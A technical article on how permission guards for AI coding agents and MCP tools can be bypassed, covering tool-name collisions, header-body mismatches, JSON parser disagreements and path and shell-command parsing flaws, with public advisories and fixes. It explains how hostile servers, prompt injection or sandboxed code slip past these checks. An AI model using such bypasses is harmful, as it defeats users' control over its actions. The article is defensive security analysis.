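Version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw. The advisory does not describe the code change, so Tencent may have changed the join, the registry or both. Either change could have prevented the overwrite. A join that always gave different tools different names would have produced no duplicates, and a registry that refused duplicates would have rejected the second tool.

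A few versions before the repair, Tencent had made the client replace dots with underscores in MCP tool names. The change is sensible for compatibility, but it also makes merging more likely. After the repair, in version 0.3.3, Tencent began limiting the length of tool names.

### Shortening long names

No fixed rule can convert every MCP name to fit a provider's limits without making some of them identical. MCP's recommended alphabet has 65 characters, and its names can be up to 128 characters long. OpenAI's alphabet has 64 characters, without the dot, and its names can be up to 64 characters long. MCP's rules allow far more names than OpenAI's, so some MCP names must be converted to the same OpenAI name. The same is true of Anthropic's current rules, which allow names as long as MCP's but exclude the dot. A client can still make sure that the tools it has loaded all have different names.

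A server's developer can't solve this alone, because the limit applies to the name after the client has added its prefix. For example, the web publishing system Drupal has a module that offers its functions over MCP. In *Enforce Character limits for MCP tools with Tool API*, yautja_cetanu explained that the module kept its names within 64 characters, but Claude Code's prefix pushed some of them over that limit.

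Some software shortens tool names by truncating the words in them. *MCP Tool Name Shortening* describes the method used by ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools from a Harvard laboratory. The method keeps the first word and very short words whole and cuts the others to four letters, which shortens `FDA_get_info_on_conditions_for_doctor_consultation_by_drug_name` from 63 characters to 47. "Consultation" and "consent" would both become "cons". When two shortened names are the same, ToolUniverse adds a number to distinguish them. But if the number depends on the order in which the tools load, a rule written for one tool could apply to the other after a restart.

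Drupal's module ended each tool's name with an MD5 digest, a fingerprint of 32 hexadecimal digits computed from data. This made the names unique and predictable in length, but jibla objected in *Improve tools naming* that people could not easily tell which tool a name referred to. Anyone approving calls by name would have the same difficulty. A proposal on Drupal's issue tracker would keep only the first eight digits, freeing 24 characters while retaining "reasonable collision resistance".

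Eight hexadecimal digits hold 32 bits, so there are N = 2³² possible suffixes, or about 4.3 billion. Among n names there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the suffixes behave like random draws, each pair clashes with probability 1/N, so the chance of at least one clash is approximately

n² / 2N.

With 10,000 names, the chance of an accidental clash is 100 million divided by 8.6 billion, or about 1.2%. With 100 names, a more realistic number for one agent, it is roughly one in 860,000. So "reasonable" seems right for accidental clashes.

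But anyone can compute MD5, so an attacker can try names in private until one produces the same suffix as a tool the user trusts. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, a modest job for a modern computer. Matching any one of 10,000 existing suffixes takes only about 430,000 attempts. A much longer suffix from a stronger hash function would make the search impractical, and so would mixing a secret key into the hash. It's simpler to compare each new name with those already in the list, which catches both accidental and deliberate clashes.

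### What clients do with duplicates

When a client does find a duplicate, its response determines which tool a rule written by name covers. In WeKnora, the last registration took precedence by oversight, but some products do this on purpose. In the MCP registry of the game engine Unity, a tool registered while the program is running overrides an automatically discovered tool with the same name. This is convenient for developers who want to replace their own tools, but an allow rule then applies to whatever was registered last, which could be a tool that did not exist when the user wrote the rule.

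Zeph, an agent project written in Rust, keeps the first tool instead. Its documentation warns that "one tool silently shadows the other regardless of trust", because the executor selects a tool only by its cleaned-up name. This is an improvement because a server that connects later can't take over the name, but a server that connects early can still hold a name that the user associated with a different server. Zeph has a function that finds these clashes and lists both servers with their trust levels, so the client can report them.

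Shadowing mainly weakens allow rules, as merged usernames do, whereas giving a duplicate a new name can take a forbidden tool off a denylist.

A client can also refuse the duplicate. According to Microsoft Research, the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, raises an error when two servers share a tool name. In web development, Vite DevTools' *DF0015* documents a similar error, meant to give a call "an unambiguous target". Refusing duplicates means that a name in a rule refers to at most one tool at a time. But a user can't combine two legitimate servers that both offer `search`, and a hostile server could keep another from loading by registering the other's tool names first.

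Adding a prefix to tool names keeps both tools. Claude Code does this automatically, while Spring, a Java framework, lets developers write their own prefix rule or turn prefixes off. A permission rule can then name the server as well as the tool, provided that no two server-tool pairs get the same name and the guard compares the whole name. People who approve calls have to read the whole name too. Adobe's *Tool naming conventions* tells users, "You can generally ignore the prefix; the agent chooses the server." That is reasonable for everyday use, but a person who follows it when approving calls checks only the part of the name that any server can copy.

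Prefixing and refusing work well together. The client prefixes every name, then rejects any duplicates that remain. It has to repeat the check whenever a server changes its list of tools, and 226 of the servers in the Microsoft Research survey declared that they could change theirs. Even a unique name doesn't fully identify an action, because the action also depends on the arguments and the tool's definition. A server can change that definition after the user has approved the tool.

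### Namespaces in the client or in the protocol

A namespace is the scope within which a name is meant to be unique. MCP defines one for each server and leaves clients to distinguish between tools that share a name on different servers. There is a good case for this, because only the client knows which servers the user has connected, and names need to be distinct only among those. Servers can't be trusted to label themselves, and a global namespace would need someone to decide who may use the label `github`, as registrars do for internet domains. Microsoft Research also recognizes advantages in keeping MCP light while models and their uses are changing quickly.

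Even so, Microsoft Research wants MCP to adopt formal namespaces quickly. If each client invents its own scheme, each can repeat WeKnora's mistake. The same tool also ends up with different names in different clients, so a company can't write one rule and use it everywhere. A client's prefix also can't distinguish between servers combined behind a proxy, because the proxy appears to the client as a single server. Whether those servers' tools have distinct names depends on how the proxy merges them, which isn't visible to the client. Microsoft Research adds that hierarchical namespaces would let a model choose a category first and then a tool within it.

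The best arguments for leaving naming to clients concern who assigns the labels, while the best arguments for putting it in the protocol concern how a label and a tool's name are combined. MCP could therefore let each client assign its own labels but standardize how they are combined with tool names, either by defining separate fields for the two or by specifying one injective way of joining them. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes something similar between an application and a model provider. A developer can declare a namespace called `crm` and put the function `list_open_orders` inside it, with the two names in separate fields. OpenAI recommends this mainly because it saves tokens and its models search namespaces well, but a guard that receives the label and the name separately also doesn't have to guess where one ends and the other begins.

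The MCP document that only recommends unique tool names sets stricter rules for some other names. It requires clients that use MCP's web transport to discard a tool if two of the header labels for its arguments match when capitalization is ignored. An equally strict rule against duplicate tool names within a server would be a small change. Clients would still have to check the merged list, because two servers could both offer `search`.

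## One call parsed by several programs

A unique tool name is of little use if two programs find different names in the same message. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) describes the programs that a call usually passes through between the model and the tool, most of which parse it again. The model provider's software turns the model's text into a tool call, and a gateway may translate the call from one provider's format into another's. The client library parses it to find the tool and often to check the arguments against the schema. The guard parses it to decide whether it may run, and the executor parses it to run it. Each program may use a different parsing library.

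### A second copy of the name

A call to a remote MCP server is sent as an HTTP request, which has headers and a body. The body uses JSON-RPC, a convention for writing function calls as JSON messages. Until July 2026, only the body contained the tool's name. Every call went to the same web address, so a gateway that wanted to treat some tools differently had to parse the whole body of each request. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* points out that rate limiters and firewalls unable to parse JSON-RPC could not distinguish a request for a list of tools from a money transfer.

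MCP's Transports Working Group addressed this in February with the proposal SEP-2243, *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026). The client copies the type of request into the `Mcp-Method` header and the tool's name into `Mcp-Name`. A server's developer can also mark individual arguments for copying, so that a database tool's `region` argument appears in `Mcp-Param-Region`. The group also considered putting this information in the web address, which some web frameworks handle more easily and servers typically log by default, but that would have required a major update to every existing MCP server. Headers need only small changes to clients, and all the major load balancers and nine of eleven popular rate-limiting products can already act on them.

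*A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a rule that a security team might ask for, which allows each customer at most ten database queries per minute and allows none in a certain region from test machines. Before the July revision, the people running the gateway would probably have refused, because parsing every request body took a lot of computation and many firewalls couldn't do it. With the new headers, the gateway only has to count requests and compare a few short strings.

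The drawback is that every call now names its tool twice. A load balancer might choose a server by the name in the header while the server runs the tool named in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* therefore requires any server or gateway that processes the body to compare the two copies and reject the request if they differ. The server answers with HTTP status 400 (bad request) and a `HeaderMismatch` error with the code -32020. It returns the same error if a required header is missing or contains illegal characters. The accepted text of SEP-2243 gave the code as -32001, and Körbächer found that number still in the documentation of MCP's C# library after the project had changed it.

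Write h for the tool name in the header and b for the name that the server reads in the body. The gateway decides about h and the server runs b, but the server runs nothing unless

h = b.

Any call that runs therefore has the name that the gateway saw. *StandardHeaderValidator*, in Model Context Protocol's official PHP library, gives the same reason for its check: routing without parsing the body "only holds if the two cannot disagree". Topcuoglu and colleagues proposed a similar comparison for web servers, but in their scheme each server records the reading it has acted on. In MCP, the client writes both copies of the name before any program has acted on either.

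The two copies can also look different when they mean the same thing. Headers reliably carry only plain ASCII text, so the client converts any other value to Base64, an encoding that uses only safe characters, and puts fixed markers around the result. A plain value that looks like an encoded one must also be encoded, so the markers always show whether a value is encoded, and different values never produce the same header. Servers must decode headers before comparing the copies, and gateways must decode them before applying rules to them. Körbächer warns that otherwise a policy on a region with an accented letter in its name will silently fail to match. The specification recommends comparing whole numbers by value instead of as text, so that 42 and 42.0 count as equal.

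### Whether a gateway may authorize on the header alone

SEP-2243 gives mixed guidance on using the headers for security decisions. It describes firewalls' inability to apply policies to MCP traffic as a problem, and it lists several authorization products among those that can use the headers. But its security section forbids gateways and servers to treat header values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have influenced them. Its examples are customer and region identifiers, which must be checked independently against the user's permissions. The section doesn't discuss a simple allowlist of tool names.

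Körbächer accepts enforcing policy on headers as long as the gateway also checks the protocol version. Servers may still accept older clients, and older versions of MCP don't require anyone to compare the headers with the body, so a request in an older version could carry headers that no program has checked. The specification recommends that gateways read the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header and reject requests whose version is too old or missing. Körbächer would also accept sending older traffic through a separate path where the gateway inspects the body.

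Posta argues in *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?* that this isn't enough, because the client supplies both copies of the name and a gateway that reads only headers can't detect a mismatch. Leaving the comparison to the server's library repeats the "someone else will validate it" assumption, which Posta blames for many flaws in other protocols. Posta was writing for agentgateway, a gateway that compares header and body itself on every request, whichever version the client uses. A gateway also needs the body for other jobs, such as removing tools that a user isn't allowed to call from the list sent to the model. Körbächer's sample configuration runs on the same gateway, so Körbächer and Posta differ less over software than over whose check to rely on.

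Tigera, which also sells a gateway, says a gateway can refuse a call based on the header alone but should parse the body before approving a sensitive call. If the header names a forbidden tool, either the header is accurate and the call is forbidden, or it is inaccurate and the server would have rejected the request anyway. Approval requires parsing the body partly because the decision may depend on arguments that aren't in the headers.

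Tigera's reasoning holds for each refusal, but it doesn't make a denylist of header names safe. A gateway using such a list lets through, and so approves, every request whose header is not on it. It still depends on the server to catch a false header.

Whether a gateway can reasonably allow or deny tools by the header alone seems to depend mostly on who runs the servers. A company that runs both the gateway and the servers can test whether each server rejects a mismatch and, if they all do, rely on the header. A company whose gateway sits in front of other people's servers has no assurance that those servers reject mismatches.

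An advantage of reading the header instead of the body is that a gateway that never parses the JSON can't parse it differently from the server. A gateway that does parse the body may get a different result. For the tool's name, requiring both programs to compare their results with the header solves this problem, because two values that equal the header's value equal each other. Arguments that the client doesn't copy into headers lack this protection, as do calls to servers on the user's own machine that communicate without HTTP and so have no headers.

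### What JSON leaves to each parser

RFC 8259, the current JSON standard, defines which texts are valid JSON but does not fully specify how programs should interpret them. Under the standard, the keys in an object "SHOULD be unique", which is a recommendation rather than a requirement. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz note that when a key appears twice, JavaScript keeps the last copy, while other parsers keep the first or reject the document.

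Suppose a bug in a client causes a request for Tuesday's events to contain the end date twice, first as Tuesday and then as Friday. The request covers one day for a program that keeps the first copy and four days for one that keeps the last. Neither program violates the standard, as was true of CouchDB's two parsers.

Large numbers cause a similar problem. The standard lets each implementation set its own limits on the size and precision of numbers. Many programs store them in a 64-bit floating-point format that represents every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, it rounds odd numbers to an even neighbour. Other parsers keep every digit, and some refuse the number. This hardly matters for a quantity, but if the number identifies an account, the guard may check one account while the executor acts on another. MCP avoids the problem in its headers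 by letting servers mark only whole numbers, text and true-or-false values for copying, and it requires the whole numbers to stay below 2⁵³ in size.

Letter case matters because of how some programs store what they parse. Some parsers return every key exactly as written. Others fill in a structure that the programmer has declared in advance, matching each key to a field and dropping keys that match none. The long-standing decoder in the standard library of Go, a programming language common in network software, works in this second way and accepts a key whose capitalization differs from the field's. JSON does not require this, and JSON-RPC, on which MCP is built, requires programs to treat field names as case-sensitive.

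Programs can also treat optional arguments differently, even when the JSON is regular. A schema can give an argument a default value, and when a call omits that argument, some programs fill in the default and others don't. The guard may then approve the call without the argument while the executor runs it with the default value.

In tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 43 of 55 pairs of deployed parsers read at least one irregular message differently, but every pair agreed on ordinary ones. A team that tests its guard and executor only with ordinary calls will therefore probably find that they agree.

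### The Go SDK and Envoy advisories

The MCP Go SDK, the official library for writing MCP software in Go, read protocol messages with Go's standard decoder, which ignored capitalization in field names, including those that specify the type of request. It also treated a few special Unicode letters as ordinary ones. The official TypeScript and Python libraries would have rejected the same messages. OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, warns that a proxy or policy layer that looks for exact field names might fail to recognize a message that the SDK behind it would accept.

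NVD's *CVE-2026-27896*, the US government's record of the flaw, treats the SDK's behaviour as a violation of JSON-RPC. In version 1.3.1, the developers replaced the decoder with a case-sensitive one from the open-source library segmentio/encoding.

Three weeks after the February advisory, OSV published another for the same SDK (GitHub identifier GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj). The replacement decoder respected letter case but treated some other distinct keys as identical. According to OSV's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026), a message with two such keys could make the SDK use the later value instead of the intended one. A policy layer that distinguished the keys would have checked the intended value. The maintainers of segmentio/encoding fixed the library, and the SDK adopted the fix in release 1.4.1. Francesco Lacerenza of the security firm Doyensec had reported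 both flaws.

The February repair had removed one disagreement with the other programs in the chain but introduced another, with much the same possible consequences. It could also have broken a working setup. Suppose a company had written its own guard in Go, using the standard decoder, and placed it in front of a server that used the SDK. At first both programs ignored capitalization in the same way, so they read each message alike. Once the server moved to version 1.3.1, the two could read the same message differently, even though the new version was more correct and the guard had not changed.

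Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source gateway for traffic to AI models and MCP servers, had a related flaw. GitLab's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026), on the advisory GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg, explains that the gateway also ignored capitalization in field names, so it could take the tool's name from a field that a program following the standard would have disregarded. It then wrote a new, well-formed message with that name and forwarded it. An earlier program that checked the original message could therefore have approved one tool while the server received a request for another, and nothing in the forwarded message would have revealed the mismatch.

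GitLab traces the fault to two libraries the gateway used, one of them the MCP Go SDK. Version 0.6.0 of the gateway, released on 5 May, reads and writes JSON case-sensitively and uses version 1.4.1 of the SDK (Envoy AI Gateway, 2026). The release notes list the change among ordinary bug fixes, and the only symptom they mention is occasional errors with some providers' messages. Someone reading them to decide how urgently to upgrade could easily have missed that the change affected access control.

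Severity scores don't settle how serious such flaws are. OSV gives the two Go SDK flaws 7.0 and 8.2 out of 10, while GitLab gives the Envoy flaw 3.7. The scores differ partly because they use different versions of the scoring system, but the assessors also had to decide where the harm occurs. In the February score, all of the harm falls on other systems connected to the SDK, while in the March score most of it falls on the SDK itself. Neither fits very well, because the harm depends on how two programs work together.

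A parser can also reject irregular messages, as LangSec recommends. Go's newer JSON library rejects repeated keys and matches names exactly by default, according to Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz. But a parser's developers have to know which irregularities to reject. The people who replaced the SDK's decoder in February presumably did not know that the new one confused certain keys.

### Running the call that the guard checked

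Many gateways inspect a message and, if it passes, forward the bytes they received. In the notation used for web filters, G(x) is the guard's reading of a message x and E(x) is the executor's. The process then has four steps:

1. The guard parses x and obtains the call G(x).
2. It checks G(x) against the policy and approves it.
3. It sends x to the executor.
4. The executor parses x with its own parser and runs E(x).

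The approval in step 2 is for G(x), and none of the steps ensures that E(x) is the same call. Stricter rules don't fix this, because the guard applies them only to G(x). Checking the arguments against the schema doesn't fix it either, because both readings can be valid, like the two end dates in the calendar example. The guard's log will normally record G(x), so it will show an approved call even if a different one ran. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend that logs also record what the executor received.

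The guard could use the same parsing library as the executor. The two would then parse messages the same way as long as they used the same version and settings. Their maintainers would have to upgrade them together, which is difficult when they work for different organizations. The guard could also parse each message with two libraries and reject it if they disagree, but the executor may use a third library that parses the message differently from both.

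It is more reliable to parse the message once and run the result:

1. A parser reads x and produces a call u.
2. The guard checks u and approves it.
3. The executor runs u, without going back to x.

G(x) and E(x) are now both u, whatever x contained. In the calendar example, if the parser keeps the first end date, the guard approves a request for Tuesday and the executor lists Tuesday's events. The client may have meant Friday, so the answer can still be wrong, but the call that ran is one the policy allows. This works without knowing in advance which messages are ambiguous, and if a new parser makes different choices, the guard and executor still receive the same u.

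Within a single program, this only requires passing the same object to the guard and then to the tool. When the guard is in a gateway and the executor is on another machine, the guard has to send text, which the executor must parse. Let w(u) be the text that the guard writes for the approved call u. The executor runs whatever it reads in that text, so the two programs agree if

E(w(u)) = u for every call u that the guard approves.

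This condition is much easier to meet than G(x) = E(x) for every x. An attacker may be able to choose x, but the guard controls how w(u) is written. It can write each key once, so differences in how parsers treat repeated keys don't matter. It can also spell each key exactly as the schema does and reject any number that some programs would round. A canonical form of JSON fixes the remaining details, such as the order of the keys.

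The guard should also drop any field not in the schema it approved. A policy usually checks only the fields its author knew about, and a later program may still use an unknown one. Dropping unknown fields also removes keys that a lenient parser could mistake for declared ones. If the guard also fills in default values, the executor doesn't have to decide whether to add them.

Envoy also rewrote messages before forwarding them, so rewriting alone doesn't make a call safe. The problem was that another guard had checked the message before the gateway parsed and rewrote it. If the gateway had been the only guard and had applied its policy to the name it forwarded, the approval would have covered the call that ran. The check therefore has to come after the last step that chooses between readings, as when Microsoft moved its web server's security checks to after the decoding. For the same reason,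 a guard that receives a call in pieces as the model writes it has to wait for the complete call before approving anything.

The executor also needs to know that the text came from the guard unaltered. The guard can compute a short code from the text and a secret key it shares with the executor, and the executor can check the code by recomputing it before parsing anything. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a design that parsed each call once, kept only the approved fields and passed them to the executor in a sealed object. None of their 7,412 test inputs got past it. Those inputs can't cover every possible message, but the result is expected because the design doesn't depend on how the executor would have read the original call.

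Parsing once creates some practical problems. The guard needs an approved schema for every tool. If a server adds a required argument, the guard will strip it until someone approves the new schema. The server will reject the calls in the meantime, so the failure will at least be visible. A gateway that rewrites the body also has to update the headers. If it removes a prefix it added to tell two servers' tools apart, for example, it must also remove the prefix from `Mcp-Name`, or the server will report a mismatch. If the client signed the original bytes, the signature won't match the new ones.

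Some tools take an argument that is itself JSON text inside a string. The first parser treats it as plain characters and leaves it for the tool to parse later. The guard has to parse that text too and pass on the result, or the same problem recurs inside the string. It can do this only if it knows which arguments contain JSON, and tool schemas rarely indicate this in machine-readable form. File paths and shell commands are also plain strings in JSON. Even when the guard and the executor read exactly the same path, the operating system determines which file it leads to.

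## Rules that identify files and commands by their text

When a rule covers a path or a command line, the guard can check only the text. The operating system resolves the path to a file, and a shell resolves the command to a program. Both use information that isn't in the text, such as the agent's working folder and the links on the disk. The UT Austin course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* warn that "a path string is not a filesystem boundary".

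### How the system finds a file

Linux follows a path one component (the text between slashes) at a time, starting at the root directory if the path begins with a slash and at the process's current working directory otherwise. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, a process inherits its root directory from the process that started it and may switch to a different one. The same path can therefore lead the guard and the tool to different files if they run as separate processes.

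Two dots in a path mean the parent folder. Windows simplifies `reports/../notes.txt` to `notes.txt` and opens that file even if no folder called `reports` exists. If `reports` is a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another location, Linux and other Unix systems follow the link first and then go to the parent of wherever it led. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) explains that the Go language's file library keeps each system's own convention. A guard that simplifies paths as text would be correct on Windows but sometimes wrong on Linux.

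Whether letter case distinguishes two filenames depends on the disk. By default, macOS and Windows treat `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` as one file, while Linux normally treats them as two. Mounting a disk attaches its contents at a folder, and the folder's path then leads to the new disk instead of whatever it led to before, according to the Linux manual that the course CS50 keeps online. Containers, which give a program its own view of the system, rely heavily on mounts, so one path can lead to different files inside and outside the container.

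A path's canonical form therefore depends on the machine and can change from one moment to the next.

A rule can also block the wrong files because its author misunderstood the pattern, even when the guard and the operating system identify the same file. In Claude Code, a pattern that starts with a single slash looks like a full path, but Anthropic documents that it is relative to a folder associated with the settings file that contains the rule. A full path needs two slashes. A user who adds a deny rule for `/secrets/**` to the personal settings file therefore blocks a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory and leaves the project's `secrets` folder readable.

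### Folders whose names begin alike

Claude Code restricts its file tools to the folder in which the user started it, unless the user grants wider access. NVD's *CVE-2025-54794 Detail* (2025) reports that versions below 0.2.111 enforced this by checking whether the requested path began with the same characters as the permitted folder's path. If the permitted folder were `/work/calendar`, the check would also allow `/work/calendar-archive/june.txt`, which begins with the same characters but is in a separate folder.

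An attacker needed such a neighbour to exist, or a way to create one, and also had to get untrusted text into the model's context. The severity score of 7.7 out of 10 reflects both conditions. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) gives 9.1, using an older version of the scoring system and assuming that the attack needs no user involvement. The lower score seems more accurate, since many projects have no neighbour with a matching name. Version 0.2.111 contained the fix, and Claude Code normally updates itself. By the time the record appeared in August 2025, Anthropic had also forced everyone off versions before 1.0.24, so no current user was exposed.

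The MCP project's filesystem server, which gives an agent access to folders the user has listed, had the same flaw. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, describes this flaw, CVE-2025-53110, as access to unintended files when a path's prefix matches an allowed directory. The server is one of the project's reference implementations, so other developers may well have copied from it.

CVE-2025-53109, published on the same day in July 2025, meant that the server could open a file outside an allowed folder through a link inside it. The server checked where links led, but Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109* traces the flaw to the code that ran when this check failed with an error, which could let the request through.

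Both flaws have a severity score of 7.3, though Wiz gives the one about links 8.4. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-53109 (GCVE-0-2025-53109)* (2025) lists versions before 0.6.4 and before 2025.7.01 as affected, and so does the record for the prefix flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) puts the earlier boundary at 0.6.3, which would wrongly lead a user of that version to think it was safe. Upgrading to 2025.7.1 is enough under either account. Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate reported these two flaws and the one in Claude Code. The same prefix test appeared in two separate programs, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make. Most programming languages have a built-in function that checks whether one string starts with another, and it gives the correct answer unless a test includes a neighbouring folder with a similar name.

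### A protected file under another capitalization

Cursor asks the user to confirm before its agent changes certain configuration files, including the one that lists the user's MCP servers. These files determine which programs Cursor starts, so anyone who can edit them can run code on the developer's computer. MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-59944, reports that versions 1.6.23 and below compared file names case-sensitively. On a disk that ignores case, a name that differed only in capitalization still referred to the protected file. The security firm Lakera, whose researcher Brett Gustafson was among those who found the flaw, explains that Cursor treated such a name as a new file and skipped the confirmation.

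The attack required prompt injection and a disk that ignores case in file names, which most Macs and Windows computers have. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1. According to Lakera, Cursor 1.7 normalizes paths and ignores case when comparing them.

Cursor's command-line agent had the same fault in how it protected its own configuration file, and GCVE (2025) lists the flaw separately as CVE-2025-61593. It affected versions up to and including 1.7, the version that fixed the fault in the editor. When the record appeared on 3 October 2025, the developers had written a fix but not yet released it. The company that reported the flaw to the catalogue scored it 7.1. NVD scored it 8.8 because it considered the attack easy and thought the attacker would need no prior access.

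Lakera concludes that guards should judge intent instead of syntax. That could help with unanticipated spellings, but the repair restored the confirmation prompt by changing only how the guard compares names. Only a model or a person can judge intent, and both miss some harmful actions even when the names are clear.

### How a shell reads a command

A shell is the program that runs typed commands, and Bash is the usual one on Linux. It turns a line of text into an action roughly as follows:

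1. It divides the line into separate commands at operators such as `;` and `&&`.
2. It divides each command into words, mostly at spaces, and uses quotation marks to keep some words together.
3. It replaces variables with their values, nested commands with their output, and wildcard patterns with the names of matching files.
4. It sets up redirections, which send output to a file or take input from one.
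5. It looks up the first word among its own aliases, functions and built-in commands, and then in a list of folders that hold programs.
6. It gives the operating system a program and a list of arguments.

The program then interprets the arguments by its own rules, deciding which are options and which are data.

A guard that matches a pattern against the original line has to predict the outcome of all these steps. It is in effect a second parser for the shell's language, usually a much simpler one. A more complete parser would help with the first two steps, which depend mainly on the text, but the third and fifth depend on the state of the machine. For example, in `wc -l *.txt`, which counts lines, the program receives the names of whatever text files are in the folder instead of the asterisk. A file's name can also look like an option, so when any of a command's options could write files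 or run other programs, Claude Code asks the user before running that command with a wildcard.

The lookup in the fifth step can also cause a guard to misjudge a command. The `which` command shows where a program is, and Claude Code treats it as harmless, but a shell can inherit a function named `which` that does something else. In a release on 30 October 2026, Anthropic changed the shell that Claude Code uses so that it clears any inherited definition of `which`. In November it made Claude Code apply the same path checks to `cp` and `mv`, which copy and move files, whether a command calls them by location or by short name. Sixteen months after the first of these records, the developers were still finding spellings of common commands that the guard handled differently.

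### Matching patterns against commands

Claude Code's guard imitates much of the shell to apply its rules. It splits a line at the shell's operators and runs the line without a prompt only if every part has permission. A deny rule applies if any part matches, including a command nested inside another. Before comparing, the guard removes certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another command with a time limit. A deny rule matches regardless of any variables set at the start of a command, whereas an allow rule matches only if those variables are known to be safe.

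The spacing of a pattern also matters. The rule `ls *` allows the `ls` command with any arguments. Without the space, `ls*` also allows `lsof`, a different program. This is the same kind of mistake as the neighbouring-folder one.

For PowerShell, a shell common on Windows, Claude Code builds a full syntax tree of the command and replaces common aliases with the command's main name before checking it against the rules. A rule for `Get-ChildItem`, which lists a folder, therefore also covers the short forms `gci` and `dir`. This canonicalization works only for aliases on the guard's list. WorkBuddy, another agent product, is stricter about redirections. Under its *Permission Rules*, an allow rule covers a command containing a redirection only if the rule matches the whole command exactly.

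Anthropic calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to let `curl`, a download program, contact only GitHub. The rule expects the web address right after the program's name, so it doesn't match if an option comes first or the address is in a variable. For an allow rule, this only causes an unnecessary prompt. A redirect is worse, because the address in the command may send `curl` from one site to another. Anthropic suggests blocking such programs in the shell and using its web tool instead, whose rules compare host names. If the limit has to hold, it suggests also adding network restrictions outside the shell. Better parsing doesn't solve the separate problem of listing every command that has the same effect.

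### Commands that passed as read-only

Claude Code runs some commands without asking for permission because they are read-only. Before version 1.0.93, errors in how it parsed shell commands let attackers bypass this check and run arbitrary code, according to MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025). The check classified a command as harmless, but the shell interpreted the same text differently. To exploit this reliably, an attacker needed a way to put untrusted text into the model's context. The flaw, CVE-2025-66032, has a severity score of 8.7, and *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists 9.8 under the older scoring system.

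Two other flaws that year had similar causes. In August, OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) described a parsing error that let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt. In November, OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) described a mistake in parsing one text-editing command, which allowed writing to arbitrary files. Both score 8.7. Three public records for one guard in four months suggest that the approach was at fault as well as the individual lines of code.

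Anthropic has since moved from a denylist of dangerous forms towards an allowlist of harmless ones. Under an allowlist, a command that the guard doesn't recognize triggers an approval prompt instead of running unnoticed. Claude Code now has a built-in set of read-only commands, and it asks for approval if it can't fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. In November 2026, Anthropic extended this approach to the options of `which`, so Claude Code asks for approval unless every option is on a list of those that only look up or display information.

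With an allowlist of simple forms, there are far fewer commands that the guard has to interpret the same way the shell does. A listed form that the shell interprets unexpectedly would still get through. The documentation still describes `find`, which searches for files, by the actions that cause a prompt, which looks more like a denylist.

An allowlist can also include commands that are unsafe. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reports that Claude Code's default list of safe commands was too broad, so an injected instruction could use those commands to read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. The guard parsed the commands correctly, so the flaw was a loose rule and not a difference in interpretation.

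### A command line accepted as proof of identity

In two adapters from Vercel, a web development company, the guard used the text of a command line to identify the program making a request. The adapters connect Vercel's AI toolkit to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode, which run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access. Some of the agents' tools run outside the sandbox, on the host, where they can look up secrets or deploy software. A relay carries requests from the sandbox to those tools, and it has to distinguish the agent's own helper script from any other program in the sandbox.

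NVD's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* explains that the relay accepted a request from any process whose command line contained the helper script's path. A path in a command line may be the program that is running or merely an argument, so a different program could pass the check by including the helper's path as an argument. Untrusted code in the sandbox could therefore use any tool on the host without a request from the model.

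The attack worked only on Linux, during an active session with at least one host tool, and only if untrusted code, such as a malicious software package, was already running in the sandbox. That code could contact the relay directly, so the attack did not require prompt injection. Both flaws score 6.3.

NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes the same fault in the Codex adapter before version 1.0.29, but its text names the OpenCode package, so someone searching for the Codex package could easily miss it. Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) has the correct product in its title. For OpenCode, the description gives 1.0.28 as the fixed version, but the version field reproduced in Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) lists all versions before 1.0.29 as affected, so 1.0.29 is the safer choice.

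Vercel removed the command-line test from both adapters instead of trying to improve it. The relay now accepts a request only if its tool name and input exactly match a call that the relay has observed the model make. Each authorization expires quickly and can be used only once.

### Resolve first, then compare whole components

The prefix and link flaws have a common repair, which the UT Austin slides show in a few lines of code:

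1. Join the requested path to the allowed folder's path.
2. Ask the operating system to resolve the result, following every link and every step to a parent folder. Resolve the allowed folder's own path in the same way.
3. Divide both resolved paths into components and compare them one by one.
4. Refuse the request if any step fails.

Write the resolved folder as the components r₁, …, rₘ and the resolved path as p₁, …, pₙ. The path is inside the folder exactly when

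n ≥ m and pᵢ = rᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

For `/work/calendar` and `/work/calendar-archive/june.txt`, the first components match but the second do not, so the guard refuses. The slides' own example is a link, `/repo/exports/latest`, that points to `/private/payroll`. The link's name passes a text check, but the resolved path differs from `/repo` in its first component.

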